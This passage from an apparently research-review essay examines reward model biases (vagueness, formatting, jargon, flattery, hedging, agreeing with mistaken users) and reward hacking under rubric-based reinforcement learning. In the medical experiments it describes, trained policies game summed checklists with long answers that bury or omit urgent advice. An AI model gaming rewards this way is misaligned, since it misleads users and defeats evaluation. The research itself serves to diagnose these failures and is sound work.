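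Human annotators agreed more on some features than on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent. Agreement was 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for flattery, no higher on single pairs than chance would produce. Some of the miscalibration on those two features therefore comes from disagreement among the annotators. Agreement was 77.3 per cent for jargon, 80.7 per cent for structure and 85.7 per cent for vagueness.

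### Why a vague answer can look complete

Of the five biases, vagueness probably has the largest gap between the models' rates and people's. The gap averages 20.5 points across the five. It is about 26 points each for length and jargon, small for flattery and almost zero for structure, so it would have to be larger for vagueness than for any of these to produce that average. That would mean people choose the vague version about a third of the time or less.

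In one pair, two answers describe how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer explains that the field moved to transformer models such as BERT, which developers can fine-tune on dialogues containing ambiguity. The vague answer covers eight labelled topics, including data, methods, evaluation, applications and future directions, with little detail on any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher.

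A reader who skimmed the second answer could easily take it for the more complete one. It has a heading for everything the question might need, but a reader can't learn what the applications are from a heading such as "Diverse Applications". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false. For example, "Exercise supports health" is harder to disprove than a specific claim about visceral fat and diabetes risk.

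The vague and specific versions differ in breadth as well as precision, so the design does not completely isolate vagueness. The instructions for the vague version asked for an overview that touches on more topics, while those for the specific version asked for more depth on the most relevant topic at roughly the same length. Breadth can be a merit when a question needs several points, so a reward model that favours it is not always wrong. The vague answer in the example also looks more like a list, so the preference for structure may have contributed. The questions needed expert knowledge, so the researchers labelled these pairs themselves. They agreed with one another more than the annotators did on any other feature, but they knew what the study was looking for.

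Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three general language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better answer in the same pairs. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Replacing a learned reward model with a prompted language model would not remove these preferences, and it could strengthen the preference for flattery.

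### How much comes from the training data

Two of the five preferences, for lists and for jargon, have an obvious source in the Skywork data. The annotators also preferred lists, and when only one of two answers used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time.

The jargon figure is puzzling because people chose the technical version in only 20.9 per cent of the controlled pairs. One explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real knowledge of the subject, which annotators reward. The rewriting adds the terms without the knowledge. A reward model that learned to favour the terms themselves would still favour them in the rewritten answers, as the models seem to have done. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer another explanation, that annotators notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

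Across the controlled pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, and conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because on average the models tended to choose the answer with more of a feature, while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less.

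Magnified imbalances in the training data are a less convincing explanation for the bias toward vague answers. The correlation between vagueness and human choice was about the same in that data as in the controlled pairs, where people mostly chose the specific answer. Annotators therefore don't appear to have directly taught the models to score vague answers higher. The models may have learned to reward breadth, or a layout that suggests breadth, but no experiment here tests which.

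A reward model's bias toward polish may also come from the language model it is built on, not only from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models. Their scores reflected systematically different values, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same source and amount of preference data. The paper traces the difference to the probabilities that the underlying language models already assigned to words before reward training. It studies values rather than polish, but a preference for a certain tone or layout could arise in the same way, and cleaner preference data alone might not remove it.

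### Hedged answers and mistaken users

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by adding a stock phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a capable reward model should score a correct answer stated directly highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a wrong answer stated directly. This ordering allows a small penalty for hedging a correct answer, but not one large enough to rank that answer below a wrong one.

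When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged, whereas the proposed order ranks hedged wrong answers higher.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. A good reward model would favour "high" on questions where it ranks the correct answer first and "low" where it doesn't. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

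These results concern hedges that add no information. Caveats that readers need, such as "this may not be safe if you take blood thinners", often have similar wording. A reward model that penalises the wording might therefore penalise these caveats too, though Fein and colleagues did not test this.

They tested whether the reward model favored agreement with the user by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, so that a lack of knowledge could not explain later errors.

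| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa followed the user's suggestion about 60 per cent of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with a correct user, but it also gave up a correct ranking more than half the time when the user was wrong. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but are built on different language models, and they agreed with wrong suggestions between 24 and 43 per cent of the time. Size explains some of that spread, since the 0.6B model is much smaller than the other two.

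Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a different fault. Their flattering rewrites mostly changed the tone of an answer, and their reward models chose those versions slightly less often than people did. A reward model that favors warm phrasing no more than its users do can therefore still score a false answer highly because the user proposed it.

### Formatting against correctness

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that differ only in formatting to find which internal features of a reward model respond to Markdown (simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type). They generated 500 pairs, each with one answer in Markdown and a copy with the markup removed. A manual check of 50 pairs found no change in meaning.

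The effect on rankings was tested by running six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles.

| Which answer has the richer formatting | Average accuracy | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88% | 83.9–91.9% |
| Neither | 74% | 73.3–75.8% |
| The incorrect one | 46% | 33.9–53.7% |

The six models score almost the same when both answers have equal formatting, but their scores diverge when the wrong answer has the better layout. The weakest model there, released with AllenAI's Tulu 3, drops from 73.8 to 33.9 per cent, so it scores the well-formatted wrong answer higher about two times in three. A benchmark that mixed the three conditions evenly would hide most of this drop, because the gain in the first row offsets part of the loss in the third.

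Markdown is at least part of the cause. When Sun and colleagues switched off ten of the internal features that respond to it, accuracy in the third condition rose by 7.3 points on average, about a quarter of the 28-point loss. The rest of the loss may come from formatting signals that the intervention missed, or from other differences in style between the answers. Small changes of tone can also lower accuracy. Adding minor politeness markers to the wrong answers reduced the accuracy of one Skywork model from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent.

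Whether formatting goes with quality depends on the task. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that a short program can detect, then tested which of them separated better from worse answers in RewardBench 2. In the Factuality part, the odds that an answer was the better one were 2.83 times as high if it had Markdown section headings. Answers with headings were the better ones about 47 per cent of the time, against roughly 24 per cent for answers without them. In the Focus part, heavier formatting went with worse answers. The odds that an answer was the worse one were 6.11 times as high if it had more than three bullet points, and 3.50 times as high if it had three or more bold passages.

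A reward model that consistently scored headings and bullets higher would therefore gain accuracy on one part of the benchmark and lose it on the other. But these odds ratios describe the benchmark's labels, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on them. Their experiments with other classifiers show that even a strong pattern in the labels may not affect a model's predictions. In data on whether one sentence contradicts another, a pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 had no detectable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested.

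### Preferences that are harder to name

Some of what reward models respond to has no simple label. Fein and colleagues asked whether scores favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they computed how probable that model found an answer, per byte of text, and subtracted the median of the same figure for the other nine:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

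The subtraction is needed because plain, common phrasing is probable under every model. A high Δs_m means the answer is more typical of model m than of the rest. Over 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, the absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4 to 16 per cent of the variance in the ranking of rewards.

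The correlations are weak, and they don't show a bias in the strict sense because the quality of the answers was not held constant. If one language model writes better answers, a sound reward model will score answers in its style more highly.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for reward models' preferences without a predefined list. It trains a language model to compare two scored answers and propose what earned the higher score. A second model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Even after training, fewer than half of the proposals passed both checks.

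Researchers drew six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an openly available reward model. One is refined wording, as when "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Another is firmer wording, with "should" in place of "can". A third is broader scope, where the answer brings in related matters nobody asked about, similar to the breadth of the vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' work. A fourth is a caveat with a number in it, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence".

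That last candidate seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging. The two studies used different reward models, which may fully explain this. Reward models may also treat a precise figure as a sign of expertise, even when it has no basis, and "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign of ignorance. He and colleagues do not report an effect size for each bias, so their list is more useful for choosing what to test than for judging how much each bias matters. They also found preferences that plausibly track quality, such as answering the request directly and breaking a procedure into ordered steps.

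### A polished answer without the warning

Suppose someone asks how to clean a shower with bleach. A complete answer has to warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners, because some mixtures produce poisonous gas.

The polished answer leaves the warning out:

A reward model that prefers polish and confidence to substance may give a high score to an answer that helps the user very little. For example, an answer about cleaning a shower with bleach might have a bold title and neatly labeled bullets, but only tell the user to use "an appropriate concentration", allow "sufficient dwell time" and maintain "adequate airflow". It promises that this "will reliably deliver a hygienic result" without saying how much to dilute the bleach or how long to leave it on.

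The plain answer includes it:

> Mix the bleach with water as the label says, open a window, wipe it on, leave it for about ten minutes and rinse. I'm not certain what else you clean with, but never combine bleach with anything containing acid or ammonia, because the mixture gives off poisonous gas.

The answers are 46 and 48 words long, so length hardly affects the choice. Formatting favours the first answer, and Sun and colleagues found that formatting was often enough to put a wrong answer above a correct one. Vagueness also favours the first, since "an appropriate concentration" sounds thorough but gives no figure. The assured last line may help it too, while "I'm not certain" may lower the plain answer's score, even though the uncertainty is about the user's cupboard and not the chemistry.

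Jargon probably matters less, because the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were close to indifferent to it. The term "sodium hypochlorite" may therefore add little to the score, but people would tend to mark it down and the reward model would not. Agreement with the user doesn't matter here because the user proposed nothing. It would matter if the user had asked whether adding vinegar makes the bleach work better.

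These findings don't establish which answer a given reward model would score higher. The effects come from different models and questions, and nobody has shown that they add together. The experiments on formatting and hedging also compare correct answers with wrong ones, whereas the polished answer about bleach contains no false instruction.

### Do people want polish too?

A defender of these reward models could argue that they have learned what users like, and that ignoring layout would serve readers badly because layout is part of a useful answer.

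The human comparisons support this for lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did, but give much less support for the other features. People chose the more technical version in about a fifth of pairs and the longer one in about a third. They were evenly split on flattery and mostly rejected vagueness.

The defence is limited even for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs were meant to have the same content, so they show that people like a list when the content is equal, but not how much accuracy or completeness people would give up for one. RM-Bench measures that trade-off for reward models, but its labels are based on which answer is correct, not on which one users choose. If the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had compared a plain correct answer with a well-formatted wrong one, some might have chosen the wrong one too, particularly if they could not check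 it.

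## How checklist scoring rewards answers that miss the main point

Under a rubric reward, polish such as headings and an assured tone should earn nothing unless a criterion mentions it. But the usual way of combining the grader's verdicts lets several minor points make up for a missing essential one.

### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. Once the grader has given its verdicts on an answer, code adds up the weights of the criteria that hold:

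R(x, y) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(x, y) / Σ wᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the grader judges that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. These weights reduce the numerator, but the denominator includes only the positive weights.

The verdicts are fairly reliable for plain facts but less reliable for general qualities. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9 per cent of them, counted by weight. Most disagreements concerned general qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Splitting completeness into small factual items makes each verdict easier but leaves more verdicts to combine.

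Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. The rubric has one decisive criterion worth 5 points and five easy ones worth 2 points each.

| Criterion | Weight | Broad answer | Focused answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | No | Yes |
| Says the pain could be a heart attack | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user to sit down and rest | 2 | Yes | Yes |
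| Lists other possible causes | 2 | Yes | No |
| Names risk factors such as smoking | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests questions for a later check-up | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **15** | **10/15** | **9/15** |

The broad answer scores higher even though it never tells the user to call an ambulance. It gains 6 points from its three extra items and loses only 5 for this omission. Adding up the points lets gains on some criteria make up for losses on others, which is called compensation between criteria.

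Now suppose that the criteria for the ambulance, the heart attack and the advice to rest form one group worth 9 points, and the other three criteria form a second group worth 6. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. The broad answer fails the first group and scores 6/15. The focused answer fails the second and scores 9/15, so their ranking reverses even though the criteria haven't changed.

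### A higher score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether training exploits this weakness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions with summed rubric rewards. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and repeated this with three random seeds.

The researchers then measured the policy in two ways on HealthBench, a public benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the training checklists in form. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria check whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it clearly tells them to seek emergency care.

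Coverage rose from 26.6 for the reference policy to 32.1 after training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers then repeated the 4B training and saved the policy every 50 steps. Most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9, and it ended at 23.8.

Clinicians wrote the consensus criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. On a set of answers that physicians had also labelled, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Scores fell under all three graders, but the size of the fall varied. It was 8 points (from 78.0 to 69.8) with a model from the same family as the training grader, and 19 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) with GPT-5.6-luna.

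Two graders that saw no rubric also preferred the reference policy's medical answers. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 65.7 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6 per cent. Both graders had instructions to consider unnecessary length, which counts against the trained policy. However, they disagreed about policies trained on science questions, and both preferred the trained policies for dialogue and writing.

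### Long answers that are still partial

The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the reference policy's 3,000. One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion requires suitably urgent advice without a wordy or unclear referral that could distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer to either ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or give advice for each likely situation.

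A reply that does neither is partial, however long it is. In another case the policy told the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters, and a frightened reader might stop before reaching that advice. The appropriateness score drops whether advice is omitted or buried, so we can't tell from its fall from 54.1 to 26.0 how often the policy left out the main point altogether.

A summed checklist favours partial answers that go on too long, because each extra sentence might satisfy another criterion and usually doesn't lower the score. In this experiment, only answers over 4,096 tokens lost reward for their length. Reward models biased toward brevity have the opposite effect, favouring partial answers that stop too soon.

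### What each edit earns

The incentive is visible before any training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers took the reference policy's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and recorded how the summed reward changed on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
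| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice changed the score no more than rewording the answer did. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one named item scores about 6 points higher. The needless test does not lower the score because no criterion penalizes it.

The deletion lowers the score so little partly because the checklists are long. One training rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. The criterion that requires a list of urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, so an answer that fails it loses about 4 per cent of the score.

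Checklist scoring also favours learning easy criteria first. When the score is a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting criterion i raises the expected score in proportion to wᵢ/Σw, however hard the criterion is. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can carry the same weight, but the policy can already write the reminder.

### Other possible causes

Halving the limit on answer length made the trained policy's answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The result doesn't rule length out, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the reference policy's length.

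A KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the change. With a coefficient β of 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9. At 0.04 it rose to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 and the answers stayed close to their original length.

Heavier weights for important criteria did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. In the chest-pain example, tripling the decisive criterion's weight to 15 would put the focused answer ahead, 19/25 to 10/25. But a real policy can also include the decisive advice along with everything else, which satisfies the heavily weighted criterion and still buries the advice. This may be why the new weights failed.

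The researchers also changed the grader that evaluated the finished policies. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every rubric-trained run, so the comparison tests only the grader used for evaluation. It doesn't show how much a more accurate training grader would have helped.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the reference policy, without reinforcement learning, on example answers released with the training rubrics. The dataset's makers had chosen each answer from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. The rubrics are evidently not always harmful, though this comparison changes both the source of the answers and how training uses the rubric.

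### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, a sentence that names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The grader gives one verdict for each group, and the group carries the combined weight of its criteria. In its simplest form, without failure clauses, the score is

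R(x, y) = Σₖ Wₖ · (product of sᵢ over the criteria in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the combined weight of group k. The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds.

To see how this changes the incentives in the chest-pain example, suppose the policy meets the decisive criterion with probability 0.2 and each easy one with probability 0.9, independently. The table shows how fast the expected score rises with each probability.

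| Criterion | Summed | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 5/15 = 0.33 | 9/15 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49 |
| Easy, in the decisive group | 2/15 = 0.13 | 9/15 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Easy, in the other group | 2/15 = 0.13 | 6/15 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32 |

Grouping raises the value of the decisive criterion and slightly lowers the value of the easy criteria in its group. It also more than doubles the reward for completing the group of minor points, because the total is still the sum of the group scores.

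The car-accident rubric has the same weakness on a larger scale. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group but satisfies the others still scores 174/233, or 75 per cent. The all-or-nothing rule can also be too harsh, because an answer that sends the user straight to hospital still fails the emergency group if it omits the instruction not to eat or drink.

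In the 4B experiments, grouping recovered part of the lost appropriateness and did not reduce coverage:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Whole checklist, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

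Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about 9 of the 28 points lost under the weighted sum, and ProRubric recovered about 11. Removing most of the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered the score by 2.3 points. Appropriateness was still far below the reference policy's under both grouped rewards.

In the last row, the grader read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10. This method used no groups and did as well as ProRubric. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on requiring criteria to hold jointly, and seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also avoid adding up criterion scores in *OpenRubrics*, where the grader reads the full rubric and chooses the better of two answers. They report from case studies that rubrics help such a grader avoid wrongly favouring overly long answers.

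The edit test results are another reason for caution about groups. With the original wording in groups, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward, and under ProRubric, adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8 points. But deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points with plain groups and 2.2 under ProRubric. One likely reason is that many of the reference policy's answers already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't reduce their credit there.

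Users sometimes want broad coverage. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards thorough surveys of a topic, the ProRubric policy scored 61.1 and the policy trained on a weighted sum scored 62.9. The difference is small and varied between seeds, but in some answers the ProRubric policy left out niche methods that the other policy listed.

### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

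A policy can gain undeserved reward because the grader credits something the answer doesn't contain, or because it correctly applies a rubric that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two causes. For medical and science questions separately, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three models that were more capable still then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

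Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training grader was rejected by all three checking models. With the weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A better grader removed much of the false credit, but not all.

Across all four runs, 36 per cent of the 53,447 false credits went to answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Grouped criteria ask the grader to confirm many requirements at once, so a weak grader might pass an answer that meets only some of them, which would bring back the problem that grouping was meant to solve. Neither study tests this directly.

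To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers took the medical policy trained with the stronger grader and compared its answers with the reference policy's. When the three checking models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the reference policy on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Reference policy | Trained policy |
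|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings required the models to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the models more likely to judge against the trained policy.

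The rubrics did little to discourage long answers. About 90 per cent of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9 per cent went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid a fault. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent on the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent on the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

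During training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more claims, including more wrong ones. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, success on presence criteria correlated at 0.44 with the number of claims and at 0.20 with the number of wrong claims. Success had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

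### Two explanations for the same reversal

Both studies found a policy that scored higher on a checklist but lower on broader judgements of quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores for each criterion. The second explanation has stronger evidence, because changing only how the criteria were combined raised appropriateness on all three seeds.

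However, a further experiment in the same paper also supports the other explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave this criterion the average weight of a group and still scored answers by weighted sum.

| Reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with the added criterion | 34.2 |
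| Groups, original wording | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, with the added criterion | 43.1 |

Adding one missing criterion to the rubric helped about as much as grouping the existing criteria, and doing both helped more. The researchers do not count the added criterion as part of ProRubric because it comes close to what the physicians' criteria already measure. The training grader also applied it poorly: DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of the grader's negative verdicts on the reference policy's answers as unwarranted. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the problem only to summing the criterion scores.

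The two causes depend on each other. Extra material raises a summed score when some criterion rewards it and none deducts enough for the clutter. A sum might work adequately with a well-applied penalty for irrelevant content. Without one, grouping limits how much each extra item adds to the score but still doesn't penalize the clutter. Regrouping the original criteria also has limits. On science questions, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the sum, and grouping those criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

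In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the checking models rated the trained policy's answers as more complete than the reference policy's, so dilution and error probably harmed those answers more than omission did. The physicians' criteria, which identify the most important point in each case, give clearer evidence that answers miss the main decision.

### When partial credit helps and when training stalls

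All-or-nothing groups raise the wider question of whether an answer that meets only some requirements should earn anything. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using tasks that a program can check. They added the same two constraints (for example, that the response must start with a verb) to each of a set of ordinary prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

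When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it initially met the two constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work.

The mathematics explains why a policy can stall. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, training raises the logit of an output (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

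probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a policy chooses a fully correct output 1 per cent of the time, a half-correct one 30 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. If the half-correct output earns partial credit of 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The fully correct output's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, and the half-correct one's at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times as fast. Eventually almost every sample is half correct and earns 0.5, so training has little difference in reward to learn from.

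With the all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is only 0.01. The fully correct output's logit rises at 0.0099, while the half-correct output's logit falls at 0.003. Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay learning arbitrarily long if the fully correct output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and outputs that share no features. When fully correct and half-correct outputs resemble each other, learning one can help with learning the other.

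All-or-nothing rewards can also stall training. If a fully correct answer appears 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight samples contains at least one only about 8 per cent of the time. In the other groups every answer earns 0, so GRPO, which learns from reward differences within a group, has no signal. Partial credit can then provide the only usable signal. Shang and colleagues found cases where the policy quickly learned two constraints with partial credit but failed to learn under the all-or-nothing reward, even though one constraint was much easier at the start.

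The medical experiments show a milder form of this problem. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

A summed medical checklist resembles the case in which partial credit does harm, because answers often include the easy items from the start but less often make the right decision. But partial credit within ProRubric's groups caused no clear loss. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the grader scored each group from 0 to 3, and 36.8 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts. The grader still judged each group as a whole, and naming one extra item raised the reward by only 1.8 points, compared with 7.3 under the plain sum.

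## How human labels decide what counts as unsupported

A factuality grader lowers an answer's score when it finds claims that lack support. Developers influence which claims count as unsupported when they choose the evidence, write instructions for human annotators, and adjust the grader until its verdicts resemble the annotators'. Each of these choices can lead the grader to penalise true claims that the reader needs.

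### Unsupported, false and other faults

Several other faults in a claim are easy to confuse with a lack of support. Suppose a user asks about a museum's history, and the only evidence is the museum's web page. The page gives 1911 as the opening year and describes the tower as probably medieval.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The chosen evidence does not back the claim | "The founder was a doctor" (the page never mentions her) |
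| False | The claim is wrong | "The museum opened in 1931" |
| Unverifiable | No evidence could settle it | "It is the loveliest museum in the country" |
| Irrelevant | It has no bearing on the question | "Many museums have cafés" |
| Overconfident | It is firmer than the evidence allows | "The tower is medieval" |

The founder may well have been a doctor. Conversely, if the web page has the wrong opening year, an answer that repeats it is supported but false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) accept this in *FActScore*, a method for scoring generated biographies. They define support relative to a source the user trusts and do not try to establish what is true in general. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, argue that this is too weak for research reports because a cited paper may be outdated or disputed. They want graders to check claims against the wider scientific literature.

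Most claims labelled unsupported have no evidence against them. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked annotators to check 320 claims from language models' answers against search results. The annotators judged 176 claims supported and 9 contradicted, and could not settle the other 135. For 7 of those 135, some results agreed with the claim and others contradicted it. Because so few claims were contradicted outright, Song and colleagues merged them with the unsettled ones into a single "unsupported" category of 144 claims. Only 16 of these, about 11 per cent, had any evidence against them.

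A larger share of unsupported claims are false when the source covers the subject well. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia, all from biographies by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 would probably have appeared there if true, such as a film role missing from both the actress's page and the film's. Three were annotators' mistakes.

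### Four hard cases

Suppose the answer correctly calls the museum's founder a doctor, although the page says nothing about her. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes such a claim as a hallucination. Its criteria require a model to use only the supplied context, and to follow that context even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. This is sensible for summarising a contract, but on an open question it penalises a model for using what it knows. To measure how often this happens with Wikipedia as the source, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for 3, including one about a memoir that its author had published but Wikipedia did not mention.

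Claims that rely on common knowledge are harder to label. "The museum opened before the First World War" follows from the page and a date that most adults know. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited factuality labels in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They told annotators to use only the evidence provided, not their own knowledge, but also to accept a claim if the evidence clearly implies it. One careful annotator could therefore accept the claim about the war, while another could choose "cannot tell from evidence", which the audit counts as unsupported. Allowing background knowledge would help here, but the label would then depend on what each annotator knew.

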